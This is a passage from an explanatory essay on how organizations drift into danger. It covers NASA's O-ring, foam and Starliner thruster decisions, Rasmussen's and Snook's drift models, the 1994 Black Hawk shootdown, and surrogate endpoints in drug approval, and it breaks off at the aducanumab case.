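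Vaughan used "normalization of deviance" to describe people who followed safety rules, though others often use it for workers who ignore them. NASA's rules allowed a flight with a known flaw if engineers analysed the flaw and the right officials signed. Engineers measured the damage after flights and ran tests on it, so they were not neglecting it in the ordinary sense, though they may still have judged it badly. The damage was no secret inside NASA, so this was not a cover-up. NASA's case also differs from what Scott Snook calls practical drift, in which local practice slowly separates from written procedure, because NASA's paperwork changed along with its practice.

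### The O-ring record

Each of the shuttle's two solid rocket boosters was a stack of steel segments. Two rubber O-rings, a primary and a secondary, sealed each joint between segments, and putty was supposed to shield the rings from hot gas. According to the Rogers Commission's 1986 *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*, neither NASA nor the booster's manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, expected the gas to touch the rings.

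A test in 1977 showed that the joints bent open under pressure, although Thiokol's analysis had predicted that they would close. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, recommended a redesign, but Thiokol's engineers doubted that the movement would cause significant problems.

Gas first damaged an O-ring in flight on the second shuttle mission, in November 1981. It eroded a primary O-ring to a depth of 0.053 inches, the deepest erosion found on any primary O-ring between segments of a recovered booster. No one reported the damage at NASA's top-level review before the next flight, and Marshall did not enter it in the system it used to track other flight problems.

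NASA at first classified the joint as redundant, meaning that the secondary ring would hold if the primary failed. By late 1982, tests had persuaded managers at Marshall that the secondary might not seal once the joint had opened, so they removed the classification. Because the shuttle's rules required redundancy, the programme now needed a waiver. A senior official signed one in March 1983, less than a week before the next launch. Two managers told investigators that NASA had approved the waiver so that the flight could go ahead, but the official denied this. Several of the managers involved still believed that the joint had a working backup in all but the worst cases.

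NASA lowered its standard further after mission 41-B in February 1984, when inspectors found erosion in two joints. Thiokol calculated that gas could erode at most 0.090 inches of a ring. In the laboratory, a ring with 0.095 inches missing still sealed at about three times the pressure in a firing motor. Based on that margin of 0.005 inches, Marshall recorded that the problem was "not a constraint to future launches". NASA had originally expected no hot gas to touch the rings, but it now expected some erosion.

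One of NASA's checks probably made the damage more frequent. After assembling a joint, technicians pumped air between the rings to test the seal. From 41-B onwards they used 200 pounds per square inch, up from 50 on most earlier flights. Engineers at Thiokol and Marshall concluded that the air could blow holes in the putty that let hot gas through. In the commission's table, gas reached the rings between segments on one of the first nine flights and six of the next 15.

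Mission 51-C in January 1985 was the coldest launch up to that point, with the joints at 53°F. Gas got past the primary rings in four joints and heated one of the secondary rings. In April, on mission 51-B, a secondary ring in a nozzle joint eroded, which meant the primary had failed. NASA responded in July with a launch constraint, a formal status for problems serious enough to justify not launching. The Rogers Commission found that Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, regularly waived the constraint. All six flights it covered between July 1985 and January 1986 went ahead.

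On the evening of January 27, 1986, with cold weather forecast for the morning, Thiokol's engineers advised NASA by teleconference not to launch below 53°F. Thiokol's managers overruled them under pressure from NASA, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. The joints were at 31°F when Challenger took off.

Vaughan thinks the engineers did not have enough data to persuade NASA's managers, but the flight record was better evidence than it may have seemed that night. The link with temperature shows up when the undamaged flights are included, because gas had reached the rings between segments on flights at anything from 53°F to 75°F. After technicians began using the higher test pressure, gas reached these rings on all four launches at 63°F or colder, and on only two of the 11 at 67°F or warmer. If temperature made no difference, chance would produce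 a split like that only about 1% of the time. Four cold flights are very few, and none had been within 20 degrees of 31°F, but this lack of data was also a reason to wait.

### Mistake or misconduct?

The Rogers Commission concluded that managers at NASA and Thiokol first failed to recognize the problem with the joint, then failed to fix it, and finally treated it as an acceptable risk. It also found that NASA had played down the problem in management briefings. *Power to Explore*, NASA's own history of Marshall, says the commission concluded that managers knew or should have known of the hazard and did not properly inform senior officials.

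Vaughan began with a similar view, since she was looking for a case of organizational misconduct and Challenger appeared to be one. Thirteen months into the project, she checked the three most controversial alleged rule violations against NASA's procedures and found that NASA had complied in all three. The commission had taken "waive" to mean "ignore", but a NASA waiver was a signed document recording that engineers had given a problem an extra review. A memo warning of "catastrophe" sounded alarming to outsiders, but NASA had assigned more than 700 shuttle parts to the same failure category. Even the engineers who later opposed the launch had agreed until then that the boosters were an acceptable risk. She concluded that the accident was "mistake, not misconduct".

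Production pressure is just as important in Vaughan's explanation, but its effect is less direct. The White House and Congress had cut NASA's budget and made efficiency the measure of success, so NASA accelerated its launches to keep its funding. Engineers and managers came to see compromises between cost, schedule and safety as a normal part of the job. A redesign would take money and time, so anyone who wanted one had to show that the joint was unsafe. The booster project's manager told Vaughan that he spent far more time on parachutes than on the joints, where "we were just eroding O-rings," because losing a booster at sea was expensive.

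Pressure also affected what senior people learned. Engineers argued for whole days over thick packages of charts at the lowest level of review, but the top level got two pages and ten minutes. The summaries left out the uncertainty, so nobody had to hide it. Vaughan calls this structural secrecy.

Her evidence about waivers is convincing, and it explains why so many careful people signed. But she probably goes too far in clearing NASA. She complains that the commission misrepresented a 1977 memo in which Ray called "no change" to the design unacceptable, not the design itself. The commission's chapter on the joint's history quotes that wording correctly. It also quotes a 1979 memo, written by Ray and signed by his superior, that called Thiokol's position on the joint's adequacy "completely unacceptable". Investigators found no reply to it. Following the rules also doesn't explain why the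 1981 erosion never reached Marshall's tracking system.

Normalization therefore explains the years of growing acceptance better than it explains the teleconference. By then engineers had stated the danger openly, and the managers who heard them decided to launch. The earlier decisions still mattered, because after so many flights with damaged rings, more damage no longer seemed a good enough reason to stop.

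### Why past success misleads

Challenger was lost on the shuttle programme's 25th flight. If the true risk of losing a shuttle had been 1 in 25 per flight, the chance of 24 successes in a row would have been about 38% (0.96²⁴).

| True risk per flight | Chance of 24 straight successes | Straight successes needed before that chance falls below 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 8% | 29 |
| 1 in 25 | 38% | 74 |
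| 1 in 100 | 79% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 98% | 2,995 |

The 24 flights were good evidence against a risk of 1 in 10, but they did little to show whether the risk was 1 in 25 or 1 in 1,000. Someone who began by thinking those two equally likely should still have given 1 in 25 a 28% chance just before the launch.

These calculations treat every successful flight alike, although some came back with burned rings. Those flights were near misses. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) defines a near miss as a good outcome that depended on chance. Such a flight should worry people more than a clean one.

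In experiments, people often treat a near miss as a success rather than a warning. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions led to a success, a near miss or a failure. Participants rated the near-miss manager about as highly as the successful one and the failed manager significantly lower, although luck had separated the near miss from the failure.

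Dillon and Tinsley's second set of studies tested what people do after a near miss. In one experiment, they gave two groups the same data on failures and gave one of them an extra paragraph about near misses. That group chose the riskier option more often.

These participants felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure. A manager could therefore accept a calculation showing a 1 in 25 risk and still feel comfortable about launching. The decisions were artificial and the participants had little to lose, so the experiments can't show how strong the effect was at NASA, where engineers argued for hours over each flight's damage. They do show that people can become complacent after a near miss even without a deadline or a competitor.

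A near miss can lead to complacency or to action. Tinsley and her colleagues studied when each happens, using examples of a household and a cruise threatened by hurricanes and an oil rig facing a storm. According to their abstract, which Schneier (2015) reproduces in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*, people underestimate later danger when they interpret a near miss as a disaster that did not occur. NASA's reviewers did something similar when they counted an eroded ring as a seal that had held.

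### Columbia

On February 1, 2003, the shuttle Columbia broke up as it re-entered the atmosphere, killing another crew of seven. A piece of insulating foam had come off the external fuel tank during launch and damaged the left wing.

Foam's history resembled that of the O-rings. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Decision Making at NASA* (2003) explains that the shuttle's designers considered falling foam dangerous because even a thumbnail could mark parts of the heat shield. Yet foam may have come off on every mission. It came off the left bipod ramp, a part of the tank's insulation, on 10% of the flights for which there was visible evidence, according to the board's chapter *History As Cause*. The board found that people throughout NASA had tolerated this without enough engineering justification. NASA had even less justification than it had for the O-rings, for which Thiokol had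 at least calculated a limit.

NASA also had a deadline of February 2004 for the launch that would complete the American core of the International Space Station. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board described the schedule pressure as "intense". Anyone who declared foam a threat to safety would have put that date at risk.

While Columbia was in orbit, engineers who knew about the foam strike asked for satellite or ground-based images of the wing. Managers turned them down. The images might not have saved the crew, but they would have been a direct way to check the belief that foam was harmless. Taking them was justified even if foam was unlikely to destroy a shuttle, because a small chance of losing seven people and a spacecraft is reason enough for a check that takes little effort.

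The Columbia Accident Investigation Board considered NASA's management practices as much a cause of the accident as the foam, and cited the Navy's submarine programme as a model. It also applied Vaughan's term, normalization of deviance, to both Challenger and Columbia. This isn't fully independent support for her theory, since Vaughan took part in the board's work. Still, the Columbia accident happened in the same organization after a public investigation of Challenger, which makes it hard to blame a few bad managers.

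### Starliner

After the shuttle retired, NASA paid Boeing and SpaceX to develop separate spacecraft to carry astronauts to the space station. Boeing's Starliner carried its first crew, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams, in June 2024. Five thrusters failed during the approach, and the spacecraft temporarily lost full control of its movement. Controllers recovered four of the thrusters, and Starliner docked. NASA published its investigation on February 19, 2026, and classified the flight as a Type A mishap, the agency's most serious category.

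The thrusters had failed on two earlier uncrewed flights, ten in 2019 and three in 2022, according to NASASpaceflight (2026). Tests before the 2019 flight had shown that the thrusters might get hotter than the temperatures at which Boeing had shown they worked. NASA accepted the risk for the crewed flight without resolving the heat problem, according to the investigation as reported in The Space Review's *We failed them* (2026). Jared Isaacman, NASA's administrator, wrote to staff that earlier investigations had often stopped at the immediate cause or accepted a fault as an "unexplained anomaly".

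He also wrote that more than 30 scheduled launch attempts had led to "cumulative schedule pressure and decision fatigue". The investigators' figures suggest how this might have happened. The programme was within six months of a scheduled launch for 41 of the 60 months before the flight. There was enough time in total for a long series of tests, but launch usually seemed too close to begin one. According to SpaceQ (2026), the investigators found that this "persistent proximity to launch" had restricted efforts to reduce risk and worn people out.

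Commercial pressure was unusual in this case because NASA's effort to preserve competition helped to weaken verification. NASA wanted two suppliers so that it would not depend on one, and by 2024 SpaceX had been flying crews for four years. The investigators concluded that the wish for two successful suppliers had led NASA to accept more risk.

The investigators interviewed 66 people about how NASA and Boeing made decisions. Interviewees said leaders dismissed dissent, and one compared arguing the opposing side to "pushing a rock uphill". Some felt that NASA had to prove the spacecraft unsafe, when Boeing should have had to prove it safe. The shuttle's engineers had faced the same burden of proof with the O-rings. Staff outside the programme felt excluded from important decisions, and interviewees described yelling in meetings about how to bring the astronauts home.

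The doubters eventually prevailed. After more ground tests, NASA brought Starliner back empty in September 2024, and the astronauts returned on a SpaceX spacecraft in March 2025. Another thruster failed during Starliner's descent, leaving only one to control that axis. If that one had also failed with a crew on board, the crew would have died.

Only part of this was normalization. NASA and Boeing repeatedly accepted thruster failures, but the other two root causes investigators identified were that NASA had kept too far from the spacecraft's development to understand it, and that Boeing had done inadequate systems engineering. One design flaw, present since early development, left the system without the required backups for the manoeuvre that brings the spacecraft out of orbit. This flaw was not a case of normalization, because nobody noticed it until shortly before the crewed flight.

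Isaacman did not make the decisions he criticized, but he had flown twice on SpaceX's spacecraft. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026) notes that the investigators finished their report in November 2025, a month before he took office. It also reports his warning that the Type A label, which covers any mishap costing $2 million or more, did not mean the Starliner mishap was as serious as the shuttle disasters.

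### Could anyone apply the label in advance?

Every complicated machine has faults that its operators have learned to live with. After an accident, investigators can always find the fault responsible, trace the decisions to accept it, and call them normalization of deviance. A volume of essays published by NASA (2006) quotes a similar complaint that organizational culture is a "slippery concept".

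Vaughan's own research strengthens the objection. She found the words "acceptable risk" in charts for other shuttle components throughout the programme, and most of those components never destroyed a shuttle. She says the Rogers Commission had examined the charts only for the boosters. If engineers accepted hundreds of faults by the same process and two of them proved fatal, the process may have been mostly sound. Accepting an oddity is sometimes justified by what engineers have learned, as when they find out why a pump rattles and confirm that the rattle is harmless.

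To tell learning from normalization in advance, someone would have to record the limit for each part and the reason for it. Whenever people loosened a limit, they would note whether they had a new test or explanation that predicted how bad the damage could get, or relied mainly on the last flight's safe return. Vaughan's theory predicts that parts whose limits were loosened mainly because of a safe return will later fail more often than the others, or show damage outside the expected range. If both groups did equally well over many flights, the theory would add little to the observation that parts sometimes fail.

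The O-rings would have been hard to judge at first, because Thiokol had both a test and a prediction. It predicted that the primary ring would erode only to a limited extent and still seal, and it told Marshall that the secondary ring was an adequate backup. That argument no longer held after the primary ring failed on mission 51-B in April 1985. The problem was visible nine months before Challenger, and someone at NASA evidently saw it, since the agency imposed the launch constraint. NASA then waived the constraint for flight after flight without fixing the joint, which is the kind of advance evidence that supports Vaughan's theory.

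In February 2026 Isaacman promised that no crew would fly on Starliner until engineers had understood and corrected the technical causes and fully qualified the propulsion system. If NASA keeps that promise despite further delays, that will count against the idea that such organizations inevitably lower their standards. If it launches a crew with the thrusters still unqualified because Starliner has always come back safely, it will be repeating the reasoning it used for the O-rings.

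## Drift toward the limit of safe operation: Rasmussen and Snook

An organization can lose its margin of safety without a warning as plain as a burned O-ring. Jens Rasmussen, who studied industrial risk for several decades at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory, thought that ordinary work tends to move toward danger because people keep finding ways to save money and effort. *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) turned this idea into a diagram that safety researchers still use.

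### Three boundaries

The diagram shows an organization's way of working as a point inside three boundaries. Past the boundary of economic failure, the organization can't cover its costs. Past the boundary of unacceptable workload, the staff can't or won't keep up. Past the boundary of acceptable performance, the work is no longer safe, and an accident may follow if nobody can reverse the step.

The operating point keeps moving because people try slightly different ways of doing their jobs. Rasmussen compared these variations to the random motion of molecules in a gas. But managers favour whatever costs less, which pushes work away from the economic boundary, and staff discover what takes less effort, which pushes it away from the workload boundary. Both pressures therefore move work toward the safety boundary. Safety campaigns push the other way, but only for as long as they continue.

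None of this requires carelessness. People rarely follow written instructions to the letter because the instructions can't cover every situation, and civil servants can go on strike by following theirs exactly.

Rasmussen attributed the accidents at Bhopal, Flixborough, Zeebrugge and Chernobyl to organizations migrating toward danger under pressure to cut costs "in an aggressive, competitive environment", rather than to a coincidence of independent errors. Chernobyl fits this description badly, because the reactor belonged to the Soviet state and had no commercial rivals. But his model requires only some pressure to save money or effort, whatever its source.

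### Why nobody knows where the limit is

Managers see costs in the monthly accounts and hear complaints from overworked staff, but they get no such regular signal about safety. This is especially true in hazardous industries with several defences against the same accident, because when one defence stops working, the others usually hold and nothing visible happens.

Suppose a ferry has three independent defences against capsizing. Each fails on one sailing in 100, and the ferry capsizes only if all three fail on the same sailing, which happens once in a million sailings. At 1,000 sailings a year, the company can expect one accident every 1,000 years. If the crew stops using one of the defences to save time, it can expect one every ten years. The chance of getting through the next year without an accident is still about 90%, so the change looks harmless. If another department then drops a second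 defence, the company can expect ten accidents a year.

How far the crew can safely go therefore depends on what other people have done, which the crew may not know. Rasmussen illustrated this with the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise, which capsized outside Zeebrugge in 1987. A shipyard had added heavy equipment, truck companies routinely overloaded their vehicles, and the ferry carried too many passengers. The ship had also been transferred to a harbour that required a different docking procedure, and managers were pressing the crew for time. The people responsible worked in different places and mostly made their decisions at different times. Rasmussen thought that in such a situation, preventing one particular mistake only leaves the accident to be triggered by another.

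### A shrinking margin

Near misses are one of the few ways to find out where the safety boundary lies. *Going Solid*, by Richard Cook and Rasmussen, adds a marginal boundary just inside the safety boundary. People who cross it have a near miss and pull back, but they tend to move toward it again when no accidents occur. *Everybody Flirts* (2019), a blogger's notes on a talk by Cook, sums up the reasoning behind this return as "perhaps we're being too cautious".

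Suppose a factory has a safety margin of 10 units. Pressure to save money and effort uses up 4.8 units a year, and after each near miss people become more careful and restore 3 units.

| Near misses a year | Net change in the margin a year | Time until the margin is gone |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | +1.2, up to the original 10 | It holds |
| 1 | −1.8 | About five and a half years |
| 0 | −4.8 | About two years |

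The margin holds if the factory has at least 4.8 ÷ 3, or 1.6, near misses a year. These figures are based on recovery spread evenly over the year. If the factory has only one near miss a year, and it comes at the end of the year, the margin runs out just before the end of the fourth year.

Fewer warnings can therefore lead to faster drift. If the factory installs an alarm that cuts near misses from two a year to one, its safety record will improve while its margin begins to shrink. The alarm might also widen the margin, but Rasmussen expected people to use up much of any extra margin. He gave radar and anti-lock brakes as examples of equipment that users had adapted to.

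The example assumes that near misses don't become more common as the margin shrinks. If they do, and reach 1.6 a year in time, the drift stops. Drift is most dangerous where the remaining defences hide the loss of the others, or where people don't react to what they see. In Dillon and Tinsley's experiments, people given information about near misses chose the riskier option more often. If people reacted that way here, each near miss would take units away.

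### The Black Hawk shootdown

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United States and its allies banned Iraqi aircraft from northern Iraq to protect the Kurds. On April 14, 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters patrolling this no-fly zone shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters, killing all 26 people on board. GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997) describes how it happened. The crew of an AWACS, a radar aircraft that was supposed to control the flights, knew the helicopters were in the area, but the fighter pilots did not. The pilots twice reported unknown aircraft, and nobody told them these might be friendly. Each pilot made a single pass, at a speed and distance from which he was unlikely to see the helicopters' markings. The lead pilot mistook them for Iraqi Hind helicopters.

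Snook, an Army officer who had been a victim of friendly fire, attributed the shootdown to practical drift in *Friendly Fire* (2000). Planners had written rules for units that would coordinate closely. In daily work the units had little to do with each other, so each adapted the rules to its own circumstances. Maritime Safety Innovation Lab's *The Anatomy of Drift* describes this as local units "breaking away from centralized design". The adaptations worked while the units stayed apart. When the helicopters and fighters suddenly had to coordinate, each unit relied on the others to behave in ways they no longer did.

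*The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*, by Leveson, Allen and Storey, gives several examples of this drift. The rules required fighters to search the zone before any other allied aircraft entered. The helicopters flew to a town just inside it so often that they had an official exemption, but nobody told the fighter pilots. The AWACS controller for arriving traffic was supposed to hand aircraft over to a colleague when they entered the zone, but kept the helicopters because they usually stayed near its edge. On April 14 the helicopters flew deep into the zone, and the controller responsible for it did not know they were there.

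The operation's American commander had reason to think coordination was working. He flew with an F-16 squadron whose daily orders listed the helicopter flights, and he assumed every squadron received the same information. But the F-16 squadron's leader had made a special effort to get it, because his pilots sometimes flew low enough to meet helicopters. F-15s never flew low missions, so their leader had not asked. The operation had gone more than three years without an accident, and nobody had set up formal checks that might have corrected the commander's impression.

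The AWACS crew's check on who was in the zone had eroded without commercial pressure. Defence budgets were shrinking while the number of operations grew, and the crew had received only one of the two required simulator sessions, which some members missed.

### How much of it was drift?

Only part of this case was a drift away from written procedure. Leveson and colleagues found that nobody had ever written procedures for AWACS crews handling helicopters in the zone, so the crews adapted what they did with aeroplanes. The exemption from the fighter search was official. The helicopters also stayed on a different radio frequency from the fighters, but the commander testified that his staff had described this to him as a safety measure, because the helicopters lacked the fighters' newer radios. To find these problems, an inspector would have had to compare the units with each other, not just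 each unit with its own instructions.

Leveson and her co-authors also rejected one of Snook's explanations for the failed handover. He blamed a broken computer terminal that had separated the two controllers, but the controllers normally skipped the handover for helicopters even when they sat side by side.

Officials from the operation gave GAO a simpler explanation, which was that F-15 pilots were poorly disciplined. The rules required pilots to report an unidentified aircraft to a senior officer on the AWACS, who had the authority to stop an attack. About a week earlier, F-15 pilots at first ignored an order from one of these officers to break off an intercept, and the director of operations reminded pilots of the rule. The officials saw no reason for the pilots to hurry on April 14, since the helicopters threatened nobody. One thought rivalry with the F-16 pilots might have encouraged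 the F-15 pilots to shoot.

These officials had an interest in blaming the pilots instead of the organization they had run. Still, drift better explains why the pilots expected no friendly helicopters than why they fired without asking. Part of that failure may have come from how pilots learned the rules of engagement. In 1993 the Air Force secretary wrote that "pre-mission briefings are sufficient" for such missions, as quoted in Eflein's *A Case Study of Rules of Engagement in Joint Operations*. According to the accident report, briefings had simplified the rules, and some pilots did not know all the steps required before an attack.

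### Drift and normalization of deviance

Drift is the movement of practice toward the limit of safe operation, while normalization of deviance concerns how people come to judge warning signs. The AWACS controllers could stop handing over helicopters without having to explain away any sign of danger. NASA's engineers saw damaged O-rings and came to accept them while following the agency's procedures.

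Both can happen in one organization. In October 1993, helicopter pilots in Iraq complained that fighters were locking their radar onto them too often and asked for a way to talk to the fighters, but the helicopter pilots got new radios only after the shootdown. This would be normalization if commanders had come to regard the radar locks as normal, but the complaint may equally have been lost between the Army and the Air Force. The difference affects the remedy, because a stricter review of anomalies might have grounded the shuttle but would not have revealed the missing handovers, which had apparently caused no trouble until April 14.

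### Later versions and the hindsight objection

In *Drift into Failure* (2011), Sidney Dekker put more emphasis on how small and normal each step looks to the people taking it. He argued that the regulators and safety departments meant to stop the drift can take part in it. Nancy Leveson's control-based model treats safety as a set of constraints that each level of an organization must enforce on the level below. An accident happens when that control fails, for instance because managers have a false picture of what their staff are doing. Investigators can therefore look for drift by asking who was supposed to notice that practice had changed and what information they received.

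Like normalization of deviance, all these models are open to the objection that people recognize the pattern only after an accident. Rasmussen himself pointed out that investigators can easily find somebody who broke a formal rule by following established practice, since nearly everyone does. Organizations that never had an accident may have departed from their rules just as far. A supporter of the model can say that such an organization had not yet reached the boundary, so the absence of an accident doesn't count against the model. The history of the missing handovers is also partly guesswork, because Leveson and her co-authors say only that the practice had "probably evolved over time".

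The objection is weaker when someone recorded the practice and set a limit in advance. Before the crash, anyone with Alaska Airlines' maintenance schedules could have seen the interval between jackscrew measurements growing past the manufacturer's recommendation. The recommended interval was only an estimate of where the danger began, but it was enough to show that the airline was moving toward danger.

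Rasmussen preferred to make boundaries visible and let people practise near them. He thought this might be more efficient than a large margin, which pressure would wear away unpredictably. Researchers have since built simulations of drift. Dulac, Leveson and colleagues (2005), in *Using System Dynamics for Safety and Risk Management in Complex Engineering Systems*, modelled the safety culture of NASA's crewed space programme, and Helferich and Chatzimichailidou (2016) studied how long a healthcare process might take to become unsafe. A simulation can show what follows from its assumptions, but it doesn't measure how close a real organization is to an accident.

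Krasnovsky (2026), in *Toward Operationalizing Rasmussen in Evolving Software Systems*, tried to measure drift in running software. When a request from one part of a program to another fails, the program can try again, which rescues some requests but adds work. In two test runs, retries made up 16.7% of all attempts on one kind of request, well below a limit of 50%. The share had just fallen to that level in one run and risen to it in the other, so comparing only the current figure with the limit would have made the two runs look equally safe. Lowering the limit to 20% then cut the measured distance to the limit by 86%, although the software's behavior had not changed.

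The method separates changes in behaviour from changes in the rules, which accident investigators often struggle to do. But Krasnovsky's tests used scripted faults and preset limits, and he has not established that crossing those limits leads to a service failure. His method also leaves out the organizational pressures that Rasmussen thought caused the drift.

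## Cheaper substitutes for outcomes: surrogate endpoints in drug approval

Krasnovsky could measure how close software came to a limit, but not whether crossing it would cause a failure. Drug regulators have a similar problem when they judge a medicine by something quicker to measure than the outcome patients care about. A trial that counts deaths may take years, while a scan can show within months whether a tumour has shrunk. The quick trial is nearly as good as the slow one if shrinkage predicts survival, but otherwise the regulator may approve a drug that kills people or doesn't help them live longer.

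### What makes a surrogate valid

A clinical endpoint directly measures how a patient "feels, functions, or survives", according to *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns* (2025), a review by the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services. A surrogate endpoint is a measurement used in its place, such as tumour shrinkage instead of survival.

A surrogate has to do more than correlate with the outcome. People with tobacco-stained fingers get lung cancer more often than others, but scrubbing their fingers won't protect them. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice set out a stricter standard. Researchers usually test it using the four conditions listed in *Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint*. The drug must improve both the outcome and the surrogate, and the two must be correlated. Once researchers account for the surrogate,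 whether a patient took the drug must not help them predict the outcome. For example, if irregular heartbeats met this standard as a surrogate for survival, two patients with equally few of them would have the same chance of surviving, even if only one had taken the drug.

Researchers can test this only in a trial that measures both the surrogate and the outcome, which is the slow trial they hoped to avoid. A surrogate that works for one drug may also fail for another with different side effects. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls Prentice's main requirement "a very high, and probably unrealistic standard". It is still useful for seeing how a drug can improve the surrogate and harm the patient:

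drug → fewer irregular heartbeats → fewer deaths

drug → some other effect on the heart → more deaths

If suppressing irregular heartbeats prevents 10 deaths per 1,000 patients and the drug's other effects cause 30, the drug causes 20 more deaths per 1,000 than it prevents. A trial that measures only irregular heartbeats will still make it look like a success. Suppressing the irregular beats may not prevent any deaths, because a damaged heart could cause both the beats and the deaths, and the drug would not repair the damage.

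### The arrhythmia trial

Heart attack survivors who have frequent extra heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly. By the 1980s doctors had drugs that suppressed these beats, but nobody knew whether the drugs prevented deaths. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which began enrolling patients in June 1987, tested three of these drugs: encainide, flecainide and moricizine.

The patients had at least six extra heartbeats an hour but few or no symptoms. Researchers first tried the drugs on each patient and kept only those whose extra beats a drug suppressed. By March 30, 1989, 1,727 of 2,309 recruits had met this condition, according to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989). The researchers then randomly assigned these patients to a drug or a placebo. A drug had already improved the surrogate in every one of them, so if suppressing the beats saved lives, this group should have shown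 it.

In April 1989 the researchers stopped giving encainide and flecainide because patients on them were dying about two and a half times as often as patients on placebo. *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1991) gives the final counts for both drugs, after an average of ten months of follow-up.

| Cause of death | Drug (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
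| Other heart causes | 17 | 5 |
| Other causes | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 63 | 26 |

That is about one extra death for every 21 patients who took one of the drugs. Most of the extra deaths were from arrhythmia, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, and the researchers could not explain the mechanism. They also stopped the moricizine part of the trial early, in August 1991, because of excess deaths, according to Veeva, a trial database.

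Doctors would probably not have noticed the excess deaths in ordinary practice. Fainting, heart failure and other non-fatal problems were about equally common in both groups. A doctor with 20 such patients on a drug would have seen their heartbeats improve and one or two of them die, which is not surprising after a heart attack. The excess showed only because hundreds of similar patients were taking a placebo.

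### Approval first, proof later

In 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) introduced accelerated approval for drugs that treat serious diseases. A company can start selling such a drug after showing an effect on a surrogate that is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit. The company must also run a confirmatory trial, usually while the drug is on sale, to find out whether the benefit is real. The FDA can withdraw the approval if the trial fails. The US Department of Health and Human Services Office of Inspector General (HHS OIG) counts 307 accelerated approvals by the FDA's main drug centre up to 2023.

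The confirmatory trial is a deferred check, like the reactor inspection at Davis-Besse, but deferring this one can save lives. Suppose a drug will save 1,000 people a year if it works, and its side effects will kill 100 a year whether or not it works. Selling it before the trial ends saves lives on average if it has more than a 10% chance of working. The case for early approval therefore depends on how well the surrogate predicts benefit, and neither the law nor the FDA defines how likely "reasonably likely" is.

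Much of the demand for early access has come from patients. The FDA introduced accelerated approval during the AIDS epidemic, when many people with HIV preferred an unproven drug to none. The amount of HIV in the blood also turned out to be a good surrogate, since drugs that kept it low kept patients alive. Some cancer drugs have done well too. Keytruda and Opdivo received accelerated approval for advanced melanoma in 2014 and full approval later, according to Asianet Newsable's *Replimune’s First Commercial Drug Arrives*. Without accelerated approval, some patients might have died waiting for the final results.

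### Why the later trial may change little

Once a drug is on sale, its maker has less reason to finish the confirmatory trial quickly. Suppose the drug earns $300 million a year and the trial has a 40% chance of failing and ending its sales. Each year of delay is worth $120 million to the company on average. A successful trial has some value, since it removes the threat of withdrawal and may open a larger market. Recruiting also gets harder, because patients who can get the drug from a doctor have little reason to join a trial in which they might receive a placebo.

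In 2022 HHS OIG's *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* examined all 278 accelerated approvals granted by the agency's main drug centre up to the end of 2021. Of these, 104 had incomplete confirmatory trials, and 35 of those had missed a planned completion date. Four were between five and nearly 12 years late. Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurance programmes, had spent more than $18 billion in four years on the drugs with overdue trials. Some of those drugs probably work, so not all of that money was wasted. The companies were not necessarily stalling, either. BioPharma Dive lists changes in standard treatment and drug ownership among the main reasons for delay.

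A drug can stay on the market for years after its confirmatory trial fails. The FDA approved Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, in 2011, and its confirmatory trial failed in 2019. The FDA's outside advisers voted 9 to 7 in favor of withdrawing the approval, but the company refused to give it up and requested a hearing, which the FDA did not hold until October 2022. The advisers then voted 14 to 1 against the drug, and the FDA withdrew the approval in April 2023.

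A confirmatory trial may also rely on another surrogate. *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu, Kesselheim, Cliff and colleagues, 2024) covers 46 uses of cancer drugs that the FDA had approved this way between 2013 and 2017. After more than five years, the FDA had converted 29 to regular approval, companies or the FDA had withdrawn 10, and 7 were still waiting. Only 20 of the 46 had been shown to lengthen patients' lives or improve their quality of life. Inside Precision Medicine reports that all 20 were among the 29 conversions, so the FDA converted nine without such evidence.

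Liu and colleagues also looked at the basis for all 48 conversions among drugs first approved between 2013 and 2023. Nineteen were based on longer survival, 21 on progression-free survival (the time before a patient's cancer grows or the patient dies), and seven on tumour shrinkage. The FDA converted one drug despite a negative trial. Edward Cliff, the study's senior author, pointed out in AACR's *Fewer Than Half of Accelerated Approval Drugs Showed Clinical Benefit* (2024) that after conversion the FDA has less power to insist on further trials or remove a drug.

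Some of the other 26 drug uses may still have value. Seven had no results yet, and larger or longer trials might find benefits that the first ones missed. But the benefits in some of the 20 successes may have been too small to matter to patients. Some failures are expected, because a regulator that never withdrew an accelerated approval would probably be granting them too late. The nine conversions are more troubling than the ten withdrawals, because withdrawals are how the system is supposed to work.

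### Aducanumab

Aducanumab, which Biogen sold as Aduhelm, removes plaques of the protein amyloid from the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. Biogen ran two trials of the same design, each with more than 1,600 patients, to test whether the drug slowed mental decline. It stopped both early, after an analysis of the combined data suggested that they would fail. Once the remaining data came in, they showed that the high dose had slowed decline in only one trial, but Biogen still asked for regular approval.

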